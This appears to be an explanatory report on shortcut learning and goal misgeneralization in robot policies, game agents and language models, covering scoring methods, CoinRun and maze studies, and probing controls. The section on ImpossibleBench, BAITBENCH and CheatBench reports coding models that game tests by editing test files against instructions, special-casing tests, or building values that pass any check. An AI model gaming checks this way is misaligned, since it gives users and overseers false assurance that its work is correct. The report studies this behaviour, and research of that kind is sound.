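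A third check is to remove whatever the cue points to. When Fang and colleagues removed the original object, average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%. The instructions were the same, so the earlier failures weren't all due to inability. But the models still failed in 60% of episodes without that object, so the earlier failures can't all have come from following the cue to it either.

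### Step 6: run the policy and score it

The researcher must decide in advance what counts as following the cue. For the left/right robot, which has two arms, Gerigk and colleagues look at which gripper closes nearest the cube, because each arm serves one mat. Zhang and colleagues record where the gripper first closes. Xing and colleagues have people rate the degree of shortcut learning, which can capture subtler behaviour but is harder to reproduce. Fang and colleagues count any contact, so the same episode can count for two objects. In one suite, π0 touches the requested object in 70.9% of episodes and the original object in 37.1%. These add up to more than 100%, so the gripper must have touched both in some episodes. Using the first closure avoids this double counting.

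Let N be the number of crossed episodes. In n_T of them the policy does what the intended feature calls for, and in n_Z of them it does what the cue calls for. Three scores follow:

- success on crossed inputs = n_T / N
- shortcut rate = n_Z / N
- failures that are neither = (N − n_T − n_Z) / N

Gerigk and colleagues count attempts at the task indicated by the cue towards the shortcut rate, but they count a success only if the robot finishes the correct task. A robot that starts towards the correct mat and drops the cube therefore counts as a failure, but not as a shortcut. Researchers who want to know which mat the robot was heading for should count attempts at both tasks.

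A policy can fail most crossed episodes without taking the shortcut. SmolVLA, one of Gerigk and colleagues' policies, succeeded in 98% of matched episodes of the left/right task and only 5% of crossed ones, yet its shortcut rate was zero. The unfamiliar pairing disrupted it without making it do the other task. Counting every failure as a shortcut would have given a shortcut rate of 95%.

Some studies report the ratio n_T / (n_T + n_Z), which leaves these failures out. Kim and colleagues object that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same ratio as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The ratio can also improve when the network gets worse at using the other feature. In practice, when networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in 4% of the combined images on average and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers were neither.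 Restricting the choice to a few preselected labels raised the figures to 20% and 30%, partly by turning wrong answers into right ones. For example, if a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", it gets credit for "cat" when "rabbit" isn't on the list.

A policy can also succeed by accident. In two of Zhang and colleagues' five tasks, the moved object stood where another task's object had stood in training, so a policy could reach it by going to a familiar place. π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes, but in only 29 when these cases were excluded. The accidental-success baseline is the rate at which a policy would succeed without any information about the intended feature. For two mats it is 50%, whether the robot guesses or always goes left. In other tasks, researchers can measure it by hiding the intended feature, for instance by making a video game's goal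 invisible and counting how often the agent still reaches it.

If a policy follows the intended feature in a share f of episodes, and is otherwise right with probability b, its success rate is s = f + (1 − f)b. Solving for f gives

f = (s − b) / (1 − b).

With b at 50%, a success rate of 60% means that the policy followed the instruction in only 20% of episodes. If the policy follows the background the rest of the time instead of guessing, b is zero on crossed inputs, and the same success rate means that it followed the instruction in 60% of episodes. The success rate therefore can't distinguish the two policies. Their shortcut rates are both 40% only if neither policy drops a cube, and in that case the researcher still needs matched pairs or repeated trials to separate guessing from following the cue.

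Two further scores use matched episodes as well as crossed ones. Worst-group accuracy groups the episodes by correct action and cue, computes the accuracy in each group, and takes the lowest. For the left/right robot, the groups are the four cells. Average accuracy can stay high despite failures in the crossed cells if those cells are rare, but worst-group accuracy does not depend on how many episodes come from each cell.

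The paired difference measures the effect of the cue directly:

Δ = P(a | x, cue present) − P(a | x, cue absent).

Here a is the action the cue calls for, and x is everything else about the episode, which stays the same. Yang and colleagues use this formula for their tagged questions. When the cue has two values rather than being present or absent, the difference is between the action's rates under those values, for example the rate of going right with a white background minus the rate with a brown one.

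### A worked example

Suppose a team runs the left/right robot 100 times in each of the four cells and counts a mat as chosen when the cube ends up on it. The numbers are invented.

| Instruction and background | Left mat | Right mat | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left", brown (matched) | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| "Right", white (matched) | 2 | 94 | 4 |
| "Left", white (crossed) | 16 | 70 | 14 |
| "Right", brown (crossed) | 80 | 4 | 16 |

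The robot succeeds in 190 of the 200 matched episodes (95%). In the 200 crossed episodes, it succeeds in 20 (10%), follows the background in 150 (a shortcut rate of 75%), and does neither in 30 (15%).

The 10% success rate alone would be misleading, because it doesn't show why a robot fails. A second robot could also be correct in 20 crossed episodes but follow the background in only 5 and drop the cube in the other 175. That robot has mostly lost its skill, while the first has kept its skill but goes to the wrong mat. The first needs training data in which instruction and background vary independently, whereas the second has to learn to handle cubes when the pairing is unfamiliar. The ratio alone would hide the second robot's loss of skill, because it gives that robot 20 / 25, or 80%, even though it delivers only one cube in ten to the correct mat.

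In the crossed episodes, the first robot put 170 cubes on a mat, and 150 of them went on the mat that matched the background. A robot that guessed would have put about 85 on the instructed mat and 85 on the other, so the first robot isn't guessing either.

The robot's worst-group accuracy is 4%, for "right" with a brown background. Its average over all 400 episodes is 52.5%, which would change if the team ran more matched episodes. The worst group shows where the robot is least reliable, but not what it does when it fails. The score is also noisy because it comes from a single cell of 100 episodes. With only 4 successes, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

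Unlike the other scores, the paired differences show that the instruction has some influence on the robot when the background is white and almost none when it is brown. Changing the instruction from "left" to "right" raises the rate of going right by 24 points with a white background (from 70% to 94%), but by only 3 points with a brown one (from 1% to 4%). Changing the background from brown to white has a much larger effect, raising the same rate by 69 points when the instruction is "left" and by 90 points when it is "right".

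For smaller effects, the team should keep the result of every pair as well as the rates. Give a pair the value d = 1 if the cue moved the robot towards the cue's mat, −1 if it moved the robot away, and 0 if nothing changed. The test statistic that Jiang, Tan and colleagues use to compare two policies on the same episodes also works here. For n pairs from one task it reduces to

z = mean(d) / √[(mean(d²) − mean(d)²) / (n − 1)].

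Suppose the difference is 6 points over 100 pairs. If six pairs moved towards the cue and none moved away, z is about 2.5, well above the threshold of about 1.6 for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. If 23 moved towards it and 17 away, the difference is the same but z is only about 0.9. The two rates alone can't distinguish these cases. Most robotics papers publish only averages, so Jiang, Tan and colleagues could establish statistical significance for only 19.8% of the claimed records on LIBERO.

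### More episodes and more networks

Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate of one trained network's success rate. If a robot succeeds in 2 of 20 crossed episodes, its true success rate could plausibly be from 3% to 30%, while 20 successes in 200 narrow the range to about 7% to 15%. But running more episodes with that network doesn't show how another network from the same training procedure would perform.

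Like the maze agents described earlier, language models can vary a lot from one training run to the next. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data, changing only the starting weights of its final layer and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS examples that swap subject and object, they scored between 0% and 66%. Someone who trained only one network could have concluded that BERT never handles such sentences, or that it handles most of them.

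Robot studies usually train far fewer networks. Gerigk and colleagues train three per condition in simulation. In their LIBERO experiment, one variant of SmolVLA had an average shortcut rate of 17% with a standard deviation of 28 points. Those numbers would be consistent with two networks that almost never follow the cue and a third that follows it about half the time, in which case the average describes none of them. A company that wants to know whether one particular robot is safe to use can test that robot alone, but a claim about a training method or an architecture needs several seeds, with the result reported for each.

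### How general perturbation suites differ

A perturbation suite varies many aspects of a benchmark and measures how much the success rate falls. Researchers build such suites because ordinary scores can be uninformative. Jiang, Tan and colleagues trained a small policy that cannot read language and receives only a number for each task. It scored between 92% and 100% on the four parts of LIBERO, close to the best published results on three of them.

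*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies seven things: the layout of objects, the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. According to *See What Matters* (2026), it divides these into 21 components and sorts tasks into five levels of difficulty by how many of four reference models succeed. A task's level therefore doesn't depend on whether a cue and an instruction conflict. *RoboPRO* (2026), a newer suite, also varies visuals, objects and language, and it measures collisions as well.

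π0's success rate fell from 94.2% on the original tasks to 15.8% with a changed camera and 6.6% with a changed starting pose. But Jiang, Tan and colleagues point out that the changed inputs lie outside the training distribution, so a fall may show only that the policy generalizes weakly. A robot that identifies its task by the camera angle would fail, and so would one that understands the instruction but misjudges distances from the new angle. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of LIBERO episodes and 80.03% of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, but similarly cautions that the comparison doesn't establish what caused the difference.

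A small fall can be just as ambiguous. Rewording the instructions had the second-smallest average effect of the seven changes, but a policy that ignores language would also be unaffected, because a reworded instruction still asks for the task that the scene has always come with. Fei and colleagues suspected that the policies were ignoring the instructions and ran two further experiments. When they left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the part of LIBERO that varies the objects. They then asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had been to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and in the episodes they examined, the policies tended to carry on with the original task.

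## What have these tests found in trained policies?

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that ran to the end of the level always got the reward too. The coin is the intended feature, and the end of the level is the cue.

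For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

### How much the coin mattered

Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, to account for coins touched by accident. Their trained agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

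Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They averaged over ten seeds and ran 1,000 episodes per condition. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that the coin had little influence, if any.

A third estimate comes from Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), whose *CoinRun* agent reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that moves right and jumps at random reached it in 55.50%. The formula for accidental success, (s − b) / (1 − b), implies that the agent was following the coin in about 8% of levels. This is probably too high, because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and so had more chances to bump into a coin. The invisible coin is a fairer comparison because it keeps the agent's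 skill the same. Armstrong and colleagues also watched the agent play, and in one level it jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Small changes to training largely removed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went past it far less often, and more randomization helped further. An agent that ignored the coin on those levels would have lost at most 2% of its reward, but that was enough for training to push agents toward the coin. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level. Their agents then found coins anywhere, including in parts of the level where no coin had appeared during training.

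Armstrong and colleagues tried to fix the agent without any reward from the new levels. Their algorithm, ACE, used 50 levels with moved coins to produce two candidate reward functions that agreed on the training levels, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent reached the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without a human choice, an agent trained to maximise the average of the two candidates reached it in 65.42%. ACE needs examples of the new kind of level before it can produce the two candidates.

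### The wall with nothing behind it

Agents that go to the end of the level might have learned to move right, or to go to the tall wall that always stood beside the coin in training. Both rules predict the same behaviour even when the coin moves, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, which rules out the wall as its destination.

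In the same experiment, the agent's actions did not match its own predictions of reward. The training method, PPO, trains two outputs of a shared network: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and helps to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that, across 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor kept the agent moving past it. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's output would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall or turn back to it.

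### Goal misgeneralization and loss of skill

An agent that runs past the coin has failed differently from one that falls into the lava. The first failure is goal misgeneralization, and Langosco and colleagues call the second a failure of capability generalization. To make the distinction exact, they use a formalism by Orseau and colleagues that compares two explanations of a recorded path, τ. One explanation is that an agent was pursuing some goal, and the other is that a device was following a fixed rule from observations to actions. Each explanation covers many possibilities, so the probability of the path is an average over all of them:

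p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices d

Here η is the weight given to each possibility before anyone has seen the path. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new conditions is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). In other words, some goal explains the policy's behaviour better than a mindless rule does, but that goal isn't the one that earns the reward.

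The researchers checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid, where any accessible square could be the goal and a device could sense only what kind of square it was facing. A lower −log p means the explanation fits the path better.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
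| Start moved, path wanders unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second path is goal misgeneralization and the third is a loss of skill, and the calculation separates them clearly. But Langosco and colleagues scripted these paths, so the table only shows that the definition works in clear cases. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it's hard to choose sensible weights for the possible goals. For CoinRun, they judged the agent competent by watching it play.

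Shah and colleagues also require that the policy be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. Suppose an agent runs past a coin because it can't make the jump needed to reach it. This could count as goal misgeneralization under the first definition, since the agent heads purposefully for the end of the level, but under Shah and colleagues' definition it is a failure of capability.

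In one of their examples, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training it often had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, even though its observations included the reward it had just received. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck. The distinction matters because an agent that gets stuck usually earns a reward of about zero, whereas this one earned a large negative reward by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

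Nobody had designed that agent to fail in this way. The researchers had deliberately produced the failure in most of their other examples, and they note that such examples provide little evidence of how common the problem is.

Sometimes a cue stops being reliable without any change by an experimenter. In another game, Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Its training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. When it then played for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

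### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran a second test of position in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when it was placed elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. Varying the cheese's position near the corner during training helped less than varying the coin's position did in Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun. As the region where the cheese could appear in training grew, the agents did better on fully random mazes, but they still relied on position until the region was quite large.

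In their other maze test, the agent could not rely on a fixed location to find the goal, because the training goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

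Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the comparison behind this apparent preference for colour over shape was uneven. The agents saw the screen shrunk from 512 pixels wide to 64, which made a line disappear about half of the time and a gem only about a fifth of the time. The two yellows were also slightly different shades. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours, made the mazes smaller and removed the dead ends, so that an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. They also found that an agent on its way to a yellow line accidentally stepped on an invisible second object in about 20% of episodes, so they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

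Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line after these corrections. But this depended on the line's colour, and agents were split in their preference when the line was green. Some agents lost their skill when the line was blue, which fits the colour-channel explanation, because the yellow they had trained on contains no blue.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation more directly by training 100 new agents on a black background and offering them a red line and a green line, which differed only in colour. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. An agent's preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. So the apparent preference for colour over shape was in large part an arbitrary preference for one colour channel over another. The original test had separated colour from shape, the two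 features people would think of, but colour channel predicted the agents' choices better than either.

Rare exceptions are hard to find with these tests. In a further set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly skilled and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who had trained 20 agents would probably have missed it.

The cue and the intended feature were inseparable during training in these games, but they were less tightly linked in a game called Keys and Chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.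 Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

Collecting keys had been a means to the reward, but the agent learned to collect them even when doing so brought no further benefit. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

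### Atari games made easier

Moving the coin might make a level harder as well as different. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making games easier. Its tool, HackAtari, changes values in the memory of Atari games while they run.

In the tennis-like game Pong, the computer-controlled enemy moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had shown that agents use this shortcut. Maps of the image regions that most affect an agent's decisions did not show this because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that watches the ball. In the modified game, the enemy stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, which should make the game no harder for a player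 that watches the ball.

The table gives typical scores for agents trained with five algorithms, before and after this change and two others. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her child, and the change removes the monkeys and coconuts that can kill her. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, and the change stops all the cars.

| Game | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
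| Pong, enemy stands still | 5 → −13 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → −18 | 20 → −16 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 7,456 → 6 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,588 → 81 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 32 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 | 34 → 0.4 |

To confirm that the changes made the games easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people, who each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and the modified version. People scored higher on the modified version in 13 of the 15 games. They did notably worse only on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze, and even there their scores fell much less than any agent's. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from the screen image, lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 games.

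These results show that the changes did not make the games harder, at least for people, but an easier game can still look unfamiliar to a network. Painting the player's character red in Boxing cut PPO's score from 99 to −1, which does not suggest that the agent had been boxing for the wrong reason. The Freeway agents had likewise never encountered a stationary car. The Kangaroo scores are also harder to interpret because punching monkeys earns points and the monkeys had been removed. However, the agents could still have collected fruit and reached the child safely, and their near-zero scores mean that they did hardly any of this.

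Some other agents received a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Colour changes barely affected them, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses, so an unfamiliar appearance can't fully explain the losses. Pong is the strongest of the three cases in the table because the researchers knew the cue in advance, and the enemy looked the same and only moved differently. For the other games, the falling scores are evidence that the agents relied on something the change removed, but they don't show what it was.

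### Tools called for the wrong reason

Language models can misgeneralize without any reinforcement learning on the task. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often asked "What's 6?" before answering.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to solve problems using web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training problems were factual questions, which call for a search, and half were hard maths problems, which call for Python. In each training run, the researchers added one of three cues to all the factual questions and left the maths problems alone. The cues were a label that looked like an entry in a web index, the tag "[REFERENCE]",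 and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them affects whether a search is needed.

The trained models were then given maths problems with and without the cue. DeepMath is the source of the training problems, and GSM8K is a separate, easier set.

| Cue in training | Search rate on DeepMath, without → with cue | Search rate on GSM8K, without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
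| Web-index label | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| "[REFERENCE]" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Answer tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

The largest effect is 39.2 points, for the web-index label on GSM8K. Models trained without any cue changed by less than 2 points when the same text appeared, so the text alone did not prompt the searches. The web-index label hardly changed answer accuracy on GSM8K (83.0% with it and 84.4% without), because the model could search, ignore the results and solve the problem anyway. A test that marked only the final answers would have missed this shortcut. The answer tags lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

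The equivalent experiment with Python produced no such effect. Yang and colleagues added programming cues, such as the header of a notebook cell, to all the maths problems and tested the models on factual questions. The Python rate rose by about 5 points at most, and it rose as much in models trained without a cue.

The researchers suggest that a cue becomes attached to a tool only if the model learns to use the tool well. During training, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, but accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%. To check whether the programming cues were just weak, the researchers swapped the cues. Programming cues on the factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on the maths problems had no meaningful effect on Python use. The shortcut therefore appeared only when the model had learned the task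 and the cue's meaning suited the tool.

That reading is plausible, but the model never learned the maths task in this experiment. Search and Python may also differ in some other way that matters, and each result comes from a single training run. If Yang and colleagues are right, a model becomes more prone to shortcuts of this kind as it improves at a task, so a test on an early version could be falsely reassuring.

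They also varied how reliably the answer tags went with factual questions. When the pairing was perfect, the tags raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points. The rise was 11.7 points at 80% and zero at 70%. This shortcut persisted despite many more exceptions than the one in CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference. The reward may explain why, since an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing in that level, while a model that makes a useless search usually loses no reward.

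To fix this, Yang and colleagues penalised unnecessary searches. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call incurred a penalty half the size of the reward for a correct answer. The difference between problems with and without the cue fell to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy did not fall. The penalty almost eliminated searches on maths problems, with or without the cue.

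### Coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions

Programmers usually write tests to check whether code meets its specification. Code that meets the specification normally passes the tests, so a model trained to write code could learn to satisfy either one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made the two conflict. For example, where the correct output of a function is 2, they changed the test to require 3. In another version, they kept the correct test and added a second one that contradicts it. They told the models to put the specification first. No correct solution can pass these tests, so they counted any code that passed as cheating.

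The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a benchmark of real repairs to large software projects. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench puzzles altered in the same way. It passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with two contradictory tests. Some models edited the test file, against explicit instructions. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the result needed to pass. GPT-5 once created a type of value that counted as equal to any text, so that two incompatible tests both passed.

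These rates need some correction because some of the altered test files were broken, for instance because they did not compile. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, leaves out the affected SWE-bench tasks, which are 54 of the 348 with one altered test and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests. A model that repaired a broken file might have been counted as cheating, and a model that would have cheated on a working file might have failed, so the rates could be too high or too low.

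The benchmark is a crossed test, since the specification and the tests call for different code. But it can't show that the models learned a shortcut from a spurious correlation in their training, because outsiders can't inspect that training. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt, but in only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. For o3, another OpenAI model, the strict prompt reduced the rate from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt told the models to implement the specification and pass all tests, so a model that followed the tests was obeying half of a contradictory request. The CoinRun agents could not be given clarifying instructions.

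On the larger SWE-bench tasks, strict wording helped much less. GPT-5's cheating rate was 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one. Letting the models end the task by flagging it for a human worked better. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. So a large part of the OpenAI models' cheating depended on their having no permitted way to stop.

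Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Part of the trend may reflect skill, because the score counts only successful cheating, so a model that tries to cheat and fails scores the same as an honest one. The UK's AI Security Institute has concluded that training techniques also substantially affect a model's cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

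Models newer than those in the 2025 study still take shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that nearly duplicates the training data. Seven agents took the shortcuts at rates from 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) to 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6), and five did so more than half the time. A prompt about valid methods lowered the average rate by only about 6 points and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 8. These figures depend on judges' verdicts, whereas ImpossibleBench needs no judges. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of task, from mathematical research to office work, also finds that current frontier models often cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate on software tasks that the evaluation group METR has recorded for any public model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

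In all these cases, the policy's input included the relevant information. The coin was on the screen, the maths problem was legible beneath its tag, and the specification was in the prompt. The researchers learned which feature controlled the action, but not what the network represented about the other feature.

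## What does a probe measure, and how can it mislead?

Researchers usually train a probe to find out what a network represents about features that don't control its actions. Barez and colleagues say probing first became popular between 2016 and 2019, when language researchers used it to look for grammatical categories, semantic roles and sentence length in a layer's activations.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

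For the left/right robot, researchers record one layer's activations, h, for many images and instructions, and label each input "left" or "right" according to its instruction. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from h, without changing the network's weights, and score it on held-out inputs.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

P("right" | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight per activation, w · h is the weighted sum, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability. Fitting adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. A nonlinear probe puts one or two layers of hidden units between h and the prediction.

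Many studies evaluate probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen input with the property a higher score than a randomly chosen input without it. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

A high score means that this kind of decoder can recover the property from this layer, on inputs like those in the test. It may be weak evidence about what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve everything in the input. A large probe could likewise learn to read the background from the raw camera image, without using the robot's network at all.

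### Controls, and what each rules out

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model, for the part of speech of each word. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict random labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

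| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but far better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

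Selectivity is a rough guide, because the control score doesn't depend on the probe alone. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a network with random weights, accuracy dropped substantially, so the trained network's activations must have been helping the probe memorise the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives a word like "love" the same label, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb.

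A random-label control also has to match the shortcut that researchers suspect the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) considered whether a probe might detect a hidden state's position in the text and predict the success rate for that position. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on real labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for another, so they had detected something besides position. In a robot's episodes, a probe could use the time step as a similar shortcut.

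Another control is to probe an untrained network, which shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and its inputs. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word embeddings but replaced the layers above them with untrained ones. A linear probe for parts of speech still reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% on its second. Selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained layers, so the probe relied less on recognising individual words on the second layer. Accuracy alone would have suggested that this layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

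Researchers can also train a decoder on the raw input. If this decoder does as well as the probe, the probe's score gives no evidence that the network has computed anything beyond what was already easy to decode from the input.

Description length measures how hard the probe has to work for its accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block without a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. The total length is

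L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples produces a short code. On ELMo's first layer, a nonlinear probe reached 97.5% for parts of speech and 91.9% for random labels, which look similar. The codes took 96 and 515 kilobits. This method exposes a probe that succeeds only through brute memorisation, and Voita and Titov found that its results changed little with the size of the probe.

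Finally, researchers can test a probe on tasks left out of its training data. Suppose a robot nearly always succeeds at one task and nearly always fails at another. A probe trained on both could predict success in new episodes just by recognising the task, but this would not help it on a task missing from its training data.

### Predicting whether a robot will succeed

In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) used several of these controls to test whether robot policies' activations contain information about future success, even though the policies had learned only to imitate actions. They took 311,719 frames from 1,400 successful and failed attempts at tasks in LIBERO-Goal, part of the LIBERO benchmark. They gave the last frame of each successful attempt a value of 1 and each earlier frame 0.99 times the value of the next, so a frame 100 steps before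 the end got about 0.37. All frames of failed attempts got 0.

A linear probe then predicted these values. The table gives R² for the best layer or feature of each kind. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative number means worse than that.

| Input to the probe | New attempts at familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
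| π0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| π0 (robot policy) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| DINOv2 (general image network) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| The robot's own joint state | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Share of the episode elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Neither elapsed time nor task identity alone explains the result. But probes on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, score almost as well as probes on the best policies, and even probes on a random projection achieve most of that score. Much of the signal is probably visible in the scene, for instance in whether the plate has moved, and need not come from learning to act.

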